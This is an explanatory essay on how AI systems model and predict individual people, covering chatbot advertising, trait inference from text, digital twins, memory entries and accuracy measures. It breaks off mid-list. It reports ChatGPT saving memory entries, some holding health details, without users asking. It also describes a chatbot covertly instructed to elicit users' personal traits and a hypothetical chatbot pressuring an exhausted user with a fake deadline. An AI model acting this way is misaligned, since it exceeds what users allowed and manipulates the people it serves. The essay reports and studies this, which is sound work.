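# Protecting people from AI systems that can accurately predict them

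## What it means for an AI system to have a model of a person

A predictive model of a person is any stored or computed representation that lets a system forecast one individual's traits, answers or choices. Shops, banks and political campaigns built such models from purchase records and voter files long before chatbots existed. Conversational AI systems have made the models cheaper to build and easier to act on, and researchers now study when their use benefits the person being modeled and what could protect people when it does not.

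Suppose someone tells a chatbot late at night that they have slept badly for weeks and are behind on the rent. From those two facts and whatever the software retains of earlier conversations, the system can make rough predictions about the user. They will probably ignore a ten-step sleep program but might try a single change, and an offer of quick credit would tempt them more tonight than on Saturday morning. The chatbot could use these same predictions to help, by suggesting the single change and mentioning a free debt adviser. It could also use them to sell, by showing an advertisement for a mattress or a consolidation loan, or to apply pressure, by holding the loan offer back until the user sounds most worn out and then attaching a fake deadline.

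The pressure in this example is hypothetical, but companies already advertise through chatbots. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people were using the chatbot each week and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the ad auction. Reports conflict on how much of the user's history the system uses to choose an advertisement. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that the choice depends on the current topic and not on past chats or memories. *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*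 (Teixeira, 2026) reports from Brazil that the system does use history, though OpenAI says it gives advertisers no personal data. The difference matters to the sleepless user because matching an advertisement to tonight's topic takes little more than tonight's messages, while drawing on months of history requires a profile.

### Four steps from data to action

Having a model of someone involves collecting data about them, inferring their traits, forecasting their choices and acting on the forecast. These steps are worth distinguishing because each can go wrong on its own, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

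The data in the example are the user's messages, the times they arrive, any earlier chats and, if the company holds other records, purchases and locations. From these a system can infer things the user never stated, which is called attribute inference. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel distinguished recorded data from information that can be statistically predicted from it. They described a large American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. Vouchers for prenatal vitamins could reveal a pregnancy to a woman's family, or wrongly suggest one.

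Income is more relevant to the user who is behind on the rent. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) studied 2,623 Americans and found that their Facebook activity predicted their income with a correlation of up to 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation in income between people. Predictions this accurate are useful to an advertiser sorting a million people, but they are weak evidence for a claim about any one person.

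Predicting a person's choices takes more than knowing their traits. A user who is short of money, for example, may or may not take a loan at 30% interest. Forecasting a choice means estimating whether a particular person will click, vote, refill a prescription or cancel a subscription. The most important kind of forecast for influencing people is response prediction, which estimates how a person's behavior would change if the system did one thing instead of another. It is much more useful for a company to know that a reminder would persuade a customer to renew, while a discount would not, than to know that the customer will renew anyway.

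A bank has tried the last step, acting on the forecast, with about 330,000 customers. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on the trial, which researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School described in a working paper. The bank's existing software helped select whom to contact. The new process added digital twins to help choose how to present each offer. A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Take-up of a credit card was 6% higher than with the bank's usual messages, and take-up of a payroll transfer was 25% higher. Both figures are relative, so a 25% rise would turn 4 acceptances in 100 into 5. The credit card result was only marginally significant. The customers with twins also received a wider variety of messages, so it is unclear from the trial how much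 the twins contributed. Oliver Wyman funded the work and employs the paper's first 12 authors.

Software doesn't have to infer something about a person and act on it in separate steps. A chatbot can infer from a user's message that they have a low income and fit its reply to that without ever writing "low income" in a file, because the inference happens inside the computation that produces the reply. A rule against storing income data would not prevent this.

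### Language models, personalization and kinds of influence

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces the models used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. In much of the original text, people describe their lives, opinions and purchases. The model therefore learns many correlations between what people say about themselves and what else tends to be true of them, although nobody deliberately programmed them in.

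Personalization means changing what a system says, shows or offers according to its model of the individual. It includes both remembering that a user is vegetarian and picking the argument most likely to work on them. Kosinski and colleagues suggested in 2013 that an insurance advertisement might stress security to anxious people and potential threats to calm ones. According to the Economics Observatory, many customers now expect tailored recommendations, while some may resist shifting prices.

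To persuade someone, in the ordinary sense, is to give them reasons or appeals they can weigh and reject. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, usually without their noticing. Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, typically with a threat. A chatbot persuades if it states a loan's true cost and recommends the loan. It manipulates if it waits until the user is exhausted and invents a deadline. A lender coerces if it threatens to tell the user's employer about the debt. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, but some cases trouble almost everyone. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites journalists' discovery that Facebook allowed advertisers to reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

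### From Facebook likes to chatbots with memory

Much of the public concern goes back to a 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues. It used data from 58,466 American volunteers, who shared their Facebook profiles and their Likes, the endorsements users give to bands, brands and pages. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, compressed the columns into 100 summary dimensions, and used regression to predict each trait from those dimensions. They reported 95% accuracy in telling African Americans from Caucasian Americans, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Few of the predictive Likes were obviously related to the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and liking curly fries was associated with high intelligence scores.

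Those percentages give the chance of correctly sorting two people when one comes from each group, which is easier than labeling one person alone. A score of 88% corresponds roughly to a test that correctly labels about 80% of the men in each group. In the sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. Among 1,000 such men, the test would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and about 190 of the others, so around 85 in every 100 flags would be wrong. The paper warned that even incorrect predictions could threaten someone's well-being, freedom or life, and that anyone could apply the method to large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge.

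Political consultants soon bought predictions of this kind. The fullest account is the letter in which Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), closed its three-year investigation. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a personality-quiz app on Facebook. Some 300,000 people used it, but it also collected data on their friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. In June 2014 Kogan's company contracted to sell the results to SCL Elections, the firm behind the Cambridge Analytica brand. SCL matched about 30 million American voters to records it had bought elsewhere, scored them for partisanship and personality, and grouped similar people as possible targets for political advertising. The scandal broke in 2018, and the firm shut down soon afterwards. In 2019 American regulators approved a $5 billion fine for Facebook (Silicon UK,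 *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*).

It is much less certain whether any of this influenced voters. The ICO found that SCL had relied mainly on free, widely used software, and judged the accuracy of its predictions for people outside the training data "likely much lower" than for those inside it. Some of the firm's own staff doubted what its leaders were telling the public. The ICO found no involvement in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party, and it could not determine whether Kogan's data was used in any specific part of an American campaign. Clarke (2020), in *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled*, thought it was increasingly hard to maintain that the firm had been pivotal to either the Trump or the Brexit vote. A commentary in Fortune (2021) went further and called claims about digital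 marketers' power to manipulate grossly exaggerated. The data collection is well documented, but nobody ran the experiment that would have settled whether it affected voters, so the lack of evidence does not show that it had no effect.

Cambridge Analytica used data that people had left behind while doing other things, and its clients' advertisements reached those people later through a separate channel. A chatbot gathers information and responds to it in the same conversation. The user describes a worry, the chatbot replies, and the user's next message shows how they took the reply. Many chatbots now also have memory, which saves notes from one conversation for use in the next. Within a minute, a chatbot can collect information about a person, draw inferences from it, predict what they will do and act on that prediction, all in a private exchange that no journalist or regulator sees.

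### Companies that sell simulated customers

Some companies now sell the forecasts themselves. The best funded is Simile, which Joon Sung Park launched in 2025 while finishing a doctorate at Stanford. His co-founders include the computer science professors Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang. Simile's method comes from research summarized in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*. The team interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, then gave a language model the transcripts and had it answer surveys in the interviewees' place. On July 30, 2026, Simile announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). It charges clients partly by the number of simulated people they want to consult.

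Simile's *The Simulation Company* describes a model under development that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale", and lists rehearsing earnings calls and predicting the outcome of lawsuits among its current uses. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*, says the goal is to model all eight billion people on earth, and notes that the 85% to 99% accuracy Simile advertises is the company's own figure. Nordqvist mentions separate Columbia research in which twins built from long surveys did only modestly better than a simpler method using demographics.

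Simile's best-known client is CVS Health, the American pharmacy and health insurance company, which wanted to know why so many patients stop taking their medicine. CVS Health (2026) says its simulated patients, or twins, draw on 2.9 million responses, given with consent, from more than 400,000 people. Researchers had the twins weigh features of a pharmacy against one another. *The Flight Simulator for Management* reports that trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly ranked highest, above convenience. When the researchers questioned twins of patients who had stopped their medication, the answers included confusion over instructions and anxiety about the timing of refills. The work took hours, where previously it would have taken weeks.

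A CVS manager told IT Brew (2026) that the twins show why customers act as well as what they will do. The reasons are harder to check than the predictions, because a company can compare a twin's predicted choice with the real one, but the reason a twin gives is generated text that may be plausible without being the customer's actual reason. CVS says that simulations do not replace research with real people and mainly help it decide what to test. Its venture arm has invested in Simile, so CVS has a stake in the method's reputation.

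Aaru, a competitor founded in March 2024 by three teenagers, starts from populations. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) describes thousands of agents, each with an age, an income and a zip code, which Aaru builds from data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders. Its clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the accounting firm EY. In December 2025 it raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was still under $10 million. Co-founder Ned Koh's favorite evidence is an EY survey in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after an inheritance. Koh says the real figure is 20% to 30%. When Aaru's agents answered the same survey, the figure was about 40%.

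Aaru also says that its simulation of New York's mayoral primary landed within 2,000 votes of the final count. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026) cites the 2024 American election as a miss for the company and notes that the industry has no common standard for validation. Koh concedes that Aaru could not predict what Donald Trump or Jerome Powell would do, even with decades of their public statements. Errors about individual voters can cancel out in a total, which can't happen in a forecast about one person. A good record on elections or product launches is therefore weak evidence that a company can predict any particular customer.

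### What people gain from being well modeled

People have long paid for advice from someone who knows them. A tutor who can tell which step of long division a pupil keeps getting wrong will teach better than one who starts the chapter again, and a doctor who expects a patient to forget an evening pill can prescribe a morning one. Software could offer some of this personal help to people who have no tutor and rarely see a doctor. If the CVS project's findings hold up with real patients, they would lead to clearer instructions and fewer abandoned prescriptions. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the advertising also benefits users by helping to keep a free version of ChatGPT available.

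A protection that stopped systems from modeling people would lose these gains, and the sleepless user would get the ten-step program. How much protection people need depends partly on how accurate the forecasts are for a single person, which the companies' own figures leave mostly unresolved. It also depends on which uses of an accurate forecast wrong the person it describes, since the debt adviser and the false deadline can rely on the same one. Judging whether a safeguard should restrict the data, the inference, the forecast or what the system does with it requires some answer to both questions.

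## How a system builds its model of a person

A company's model of a customer may be a few sentences in a database, the transcript of a two-hour interview, or a long list of numbers that nobody at the company could interpret. A company can also keep only the customer's messages, without storing a model, and have a language model draw conclusions from them each time. The form matters for protection because people can inspect and correct a sentence about themselves, but it is hard to see what they would correct in a list of numbers.

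### Inferring traits from text

The easiest method is to paste someone's writing into a language model and ask what kind of person wrote it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented comment about getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. It could use the phrase as a clue because its training text contained enough about Melbourne.

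For the main test, the researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments in 520 Reddit profiles from 2012 to 2016 and labeling eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex and worst on income, at 62.5%. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human readers. However, the labels were the researchers' own readings of the comments, not the users' answers, and the test counted only labels they felt fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agrees with a careful reader about traits that such a reader can make out. The figure would probably be lower for a random trait of a random user.

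A chatbot can steer a conversation to draw out clues about its user. Staab and colleagues also gave a chatbot a hidden instruction to find out where its user lived and their age and sex, while keeping up a friendly conversation. Its first guesses were right 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations. Other programs played the users and were instructed not to reveal these facts, so the result is only a rough guide to how well the chatbot would do with real people.

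In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's self-reported age, gender and country. They removed every message that a filter flagged as an explicit statement of who the user was, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to guess these traits from the rest. Llama's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When Llama settled on the right country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of the person's messages.

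The errors followed stereotypes. Llama labeled half of the women as men, often because they had asked about software or finance. It got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, often calling them American or British, and it put no user aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. This system would tend to profile a young man who writes code more accurately than a fifty-year-old woman who does the same.

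Accuracy also depends on the trait. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred facts, and that one of its three guesses was right for 94.3%, though three guesses can cover most of the options when a question has only a few possible answers. The first guess was right just 39.6% of the time on how often the person received social or emotional support. Personality seems even harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), language models used interviews to predict people's scores on a short personality questionnaire. The best model's predictions of whether someone is reserved had a correlation of 0.05 with the real scores, which is close to useless. People often mention their job or city in passing, but they seldom mention that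 they are reserved.

Other records fill some of the gaps. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. Chats best predicted age, education and voting preference, while searches better predicted gender, religion and income. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) found that a language model's inferences from phone data were sometimes wrong, but often more correct and more specific than the advertising industry's. One of the model's inferences was about trauma affecting the phone's owner "or someone close to you", so sharing a phone's data can also expose relatives who didn't share theirs.

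### How weak clues add up

Few of these clues prove much alone. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users work night shifts, and one user writes at 4 a.m., asks about blackout curtains and asks which cafés serve a full dinner at breakfast time. Suppose also that each of these is three times as likely among night workers as among everyone else. The odds that she works nights start at 1 to 9, and each clue triples them, first to 3 to 9, then 9 to 9, then 27 to 9. The probability rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%.

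The multiplication works only if the clues are independent, meaning that one clue does not make another more likely, either among night workers or among everyone else. Messages at 4 a.m. on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would not be independent, because someone with insomnia might send all three. If the three always occur together, the second and third add no information, so the right answer is still 25%. A system that multiplied anyway would get 75%.

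Language models don't normally write out this calculation, but they can make a similar mistake. A woman who works as a programmer will ask about Linux, debugging and servers. A system that treats these topics as three separate signs that the user is a man is counting one fact, her job, three times.

A system can also learn more from a combination of clues than from each clue separately. Many people keep bees and many speak Welsh, but a forum may have only one Welsh-speaking beekeeper.

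### From a profile to a name

Anyone who can infer enough about an anonymous writer can try to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew from links to LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from each profile, then gave it to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, wrongly named 25, and abstained on nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

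People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to stay anonymous, and the researchers say that these accounts were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They ran a harder test on partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. From 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research, the agent correctly identified nine people and misidentified two, as far as the researchers could tell by checking manually.

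To search a whole site for one person, Lermen and colleagues had a language model summarize each account's posts in a short biography. Software then turned each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers, and picked the 100 accounts whose embeddings were closest to that of the person they were looking for. One language model chose the best match of these, and another checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. The system named an account only when the score was high enough.

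This method searched a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. It found the right account for 45.1% of them, with only one in a hundred of its answers wrong. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as employer and city, found 0.1%. Everyone in the test had an account in the pool, which a real searcher could not assume. The researchers also tested how much extra clues help, using Reddit users who discuss films. They split each person's posts into two sets and tried to match them. With one in ten answers wrong, they matched 3.1% of people whose two sets had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

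### Notes that a chatbot keeps

ChatGPT's memory stores its model of a user largely as short sentences, such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." While answering a message, the chatbot can call a tool that saves such a sentence. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved entries. The study's 80 participants, mostly from Europe and the United States, had requested copies of their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and donated them. Fifteen of the 80 had no entries.

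To find out who had prompted each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries on its own. The true share may be a little lower, because a keyword search can miss a request in unusual wording. OpenAI discloses in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without the user asking.

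The contents of the entries are more concerning. Dash and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, classify them. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of entries. It found data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health, in 7%, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries they labeled by hand. GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries, and its agreement with the researchers was much higher for this category, at 93%. But the category is very broad. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, which could be anything from a life goal to a preference.

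GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had written, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The same kind of inference could do harm if it turned a question about a symptom into a diagnosis. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's memory did turn passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. The study covered the same 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan whose histories Llama had read. Its search for user requests to save information, which covered four languages and allowed for misspellings, again found none for more than 95% of entries.

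Both teams counted entries from ChatGPT's older memory tool. A newer version, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", runs in the background and builds its picture of the user from many conversations. If no single message triggers an entry, researchers can no longer check the preceding message to see whether the user asked for the entry.

### Interviews and surveys in the prompt

A digital twin is technically simpler than it sounds. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the interview study behind Simile, placed each person's whole transcript in the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it answers, with an instruction to imitate that person. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The model does not change, so it can imitate someone else as soon as it receives their transcript, and deleting a person's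 transcript is enough to delete their twin.

The participants had filled in surveys and answered an AI interviewer's questions, including follow-ups, about their life stories and their views on current issues. Park and colleagues compared twins given only basic demographic facts with twins given a paragraph written by the participant, the surveys, the interview, or both the surveys and the interview. So that the twins could not simply look up the answers, the researchers left the questions they were testing out of the survey data and dropped test questions that overlapped too much with the interview. Twins given both the surveys and the interview did best on a general survey of attitudes, while those given only demographic facts did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer.

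### Training on records of choices

Some systems learn mainly from what people do. *TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the user model that YouTube now applies to all its traffic. The model takes in the videos a person has watched and the searches they have made, along with details such as viewing time, likes and type of device. To train it, engineers cut off each history at some moment and adjust the model to predict what the person watched over the next 24 hours. For each user, the trained model produces an embedding and a set of codes for the kinds of video they are likely to want next. YouTube stores both so that its ranking software does not have to process the history every time.

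An embedding made for one purpose can serve many others. Engineers at Alipay, the Chinese payment service, turn 30 to 270 days of a user's payments and app activity into an embedding. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) reports that they test it on 50 classification tasks.

Psychologists have trained models on choices people made in experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They trained Llama 3.1 to predict only the words that stood for a person's choice. They kept the original model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) fixed and trained a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the original. In all but one experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people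 outside the training data better than psychologists' specialized models did.

Centaur's parameters capture regularities across thousands of people, not a profile of each one. It models a particular person when someone gives it that person's earlier choices in the same task. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Centaur* that Centaur's training data did not link a person's choices across tasks. They had 591 people each complete several of 12 tasks, which included gambles, trade-offs between sooner and later rewards, and dividing money with others. Their model learned to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's behavior in another. It predicted somewhat better than Centaur in every category of task, and the gain depended on giving it the right person's record. A company may therefore learn a little about how someone would choose elsewhere from how they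 play a game.

The range of training data is growing. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists successors to Centaur that learn from large social surveys and from social media.

### Signals from the body

Watches, phones and cameras add measurements that people can't easily reword or hold back. A watch can record its wearer's pulse and movement through the night, and software compares the readings with the wearer's usual ones. A model trained on readings from people who reported how they felt at the time then uses the difference to estimate how likely the wearer is to be stressed or short of sleep. The company may store the raw readings or only the estimate. A system could learn this way that someone has slept badly for weeks, even if they never told the chatbot. But a fast pulse can come from fear, coffee or a flight of stairs, so these readings are most useful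 alongside other clues.

Hesitation can also be informative, and measuring it requires no special sensor. Binz and colleagues analyzed nearly four million response times and found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped explain how long the person took to make it. If an app records how long someone spends on a loan offer, that time might give some indication of how undecided they are.

### What other people's data reveal

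Nearly all of these methods rely on data from people other than the one they describe. A system learns from people who disclosed a trait which clues go with it, then applies the pattern to someone who did not disclose it. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls protection against this "predictive privacy". On his account, a system violates a person's predictive privacy when it uses many other people's data to predict sensitive facts about that person, without their knowledge or against their will. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz had described a similar harm in 2014. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) gives the example of researchers who showed in 2009 that they could infer a Facebook user's sexual orientation from the user's social network.

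The twin experiments give some idea of how much other people's data improves predictions about an individual. When Park and colleagues gave an open language model a person's interview and surveys, it predicted 69.0% of that person's test answers correctly. After they trained it on other participants' interviews, surveys and test answers, it predicted 75.2%, with no further information from the person. When the training and the prompt contained only demographic facts, it predicted 62.2%. In this experiment, other people's data helped most when the system also knew a lot about the individual.

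This weakens consent as a protection. If someone declines to state their income, a system can still estimate it from their purchases, provided that enough other people state theirs and the system has data on what everyone buys. Hiding each person's record within the training data does not prevent this, because the system still learns the general link between purchases and income. *You Still See Me* (2024) notes that such privacy techniques can sometimes improve what a model learns, and that knowing about similar people can help a system home in on one of them.

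*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions the belief that AI can find sensitive traits in any mundane data, such as signs of depression in the colors of someone's photographs. If that were true, it would severely challenge laws that give extra protection to particular types of data, since almost anything could count as health data. Results for text suggest that the belief is too sweeping, as a few messages often reveal a person's country while a whole interview reveals almost nothing about whether they are reserved. Wrong inferences can also affect people. If an advertising system mistakes a woman for a man and shows her different job offers as a result, she will probably never find out.

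## How accurately AI systems predict individuals

Simile advertises accuracy of 85% to 99%, but scores for digital twins can rarely be read as marks out of 100. On some measures, a method that uses no information about a person can score above 90%. Two sets of digital twins with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how well they distinguish between people.

### What the scores measure

Raw accuracy is the share of answers that a system predicts exactly. When people answer on a scale, researchers often give partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the system predicts 6, it is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83. Partial credit raises scores. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that random answers scored 0.63 on the questions in their study.

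People also contradict themselves. Someone who supports a policy in June may oppose it two weeks later, because they changed their mind, misread the question or never cared much. Researchers therefore ask the same people the same questions twice and record how often the answers match. This rate is called test-retest consistency. Normalized accuracy is a system's raw accuracy divided by this consistency. A score of 1 means the system predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers would.

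If 80% of people say yes to a question, a program that answers yes for everyone is right 80% of the time. If those people repeat their own answers 85% of the time, the program's normalized accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or 0.94. The program uses no information about individuals, and it is wrong about everyone who says no. A company could still truthfully advertise it as 94% as accurate as people are about themselves.

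Normalized accuracy can exceed 1. For example, someone who answers yes at random nine times in ten will repeat their previous answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a system that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. Its normalized accuracy is therefore 1.10 (0.9 / 0.82).

Correlation across people is harder to inflate. For a single question, it measures whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. The program that always says yes gets no credit, because its answers never vary. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins built from fuller data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second reflects the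 difference between the two people.

Some researchers instead compute a correlation within each person, across questions. That figure is usually much higher because some statements get more agreement than others from nearly everyone, and a system can reproduce this shared pattern without any information about the individual.

### Attitudes after a two-hour interview

The interview study by Park and colleagues, the research behind Simile, is among the most favorable tests of digital twins. Its latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to imitate 1,052 American adults. The researchers scored the twins on a personality questionnaire, five economic games that the participants had played for real money, and 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants repeated all of these two weeks later.

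| Basis of the prediction | Attitudes: exact matches | Personality: average error on a 1–5 scale | Economic games: average error on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Commonest or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Twin with surveys | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
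| Twin with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On attitudes, the best digital twins had a normalized accuracy of about 0.92, while giving everyone the most common answer would score about 0.75. The twins covered two-thirds of the distance between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, which is a more informative measure of how well they predict individuals.

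Park and colleagues confirmed that this is a real gain in information about individuals by comparing some of the twins with a generic simulation that had no personal data. Twins with only demographic facts matched the generic simulation on 75% of answers and the person they represented on 61%. Twins with the interview and surveys matched the generic simulation on 64% of answers and the person on 73%.

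Deleting a random 80% of each two-hour interview lowered the twins' accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. About 24 minutes of conversation therefore provided most of the benefit, and people who use a chatbot for months may well tell it more than that. The twins could look up few of the answers, because the interviews contained the answers to only about one in ten questions. The interviews gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

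Decision trees, a more conventional method that sorts people by a series of simple tests, did about as well as the best twins. They reached 72.6% using demographics and other survey answers. But the trees had to be trained on other participants' answers to the same question, whereas a language model can try to predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet.

The personality results show the problem with computing correlations within each person. The demographic twins' trait scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the real ones, but their average error was no smaller than that from giving everyone the average score. Most people are more agreeable than they are anxious, and a system can get a high correlation by reproducing that pattern. In the games, where participants chose how much money to share with or entrust to others, no amount of interview or survey data made the twins more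 accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone.

Three of the researchers co-founded the company Simile, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before Simile existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### The same people, new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the main public dataset for testing twins. To create it, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on topics including their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took them an average of 2.4 hours. According to Peng and colleagues, the first twins built from these answers were 72% accurate, or 0.88 normalized, but the first test did not compare them with twins built from demographics alone.

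Peng and colleagues made that comparison. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered topics such as sharing misinformation, luxury goods and algorithms that screen job applicants. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, twins with a person's full record scored 0.748, twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746, and the same language model with no personal information scored 0.734. Over 164 outcomes, the average correlation across people was 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with neither. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation between people.

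In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) worked out where the twins' accuracy comes from. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In four public datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the 19 new studies, they compared language models' predictions with predicting the average answer for everyone. The average scored 1.1 to 2.9 points higher on a scale of 100. The comparison slightly favors the average, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question, which a company asking a new question wouldn't have. Still, the result means that predictions can score fairly well while containing very little information about the individual.

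If people deviated from the average at random, no system could do better than guessing the average for everyone. Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61% of the variation in deviations was stable, using questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. Little of it came from general tendencies, such as rating everything highly. The digital twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific variation, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

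Richer personal records improved the language models' predictions. In the 19 new studies, predictions made with no personal information accounted for 0.1% of the variation in people's deviations. Demographics raised this to 2.2%, and the full record raised it to 4.4%. An ordinary regression that used the same records and was trained on other participants' answers reached 9%. On Twin-2K-500, the regression reached 15% and the twins reached 5%. The language models therefore missed some of the information in the records, and a company that already has many customers' answers to a question may do better with regression.

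Getting the average right is enough for some purposes. A shop that wants to know whether a discount would raise total sales doesn't need to know which customers would respond. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 to test whether twins could replace some of the people in an experiment. In one experiment, changing how a choice was framed shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same framing, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was 0.003, so a person's own twin predicted their answers barely better than someone else's twin would have.

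The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Even the highest, 0.26, would help at most as much as recruiting 7% more participants. In that experiment, the twins' average effect also went in the wrong direction.

### Stereotypes and unusual people

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in their twins:

- **Too little individuality.** On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did.
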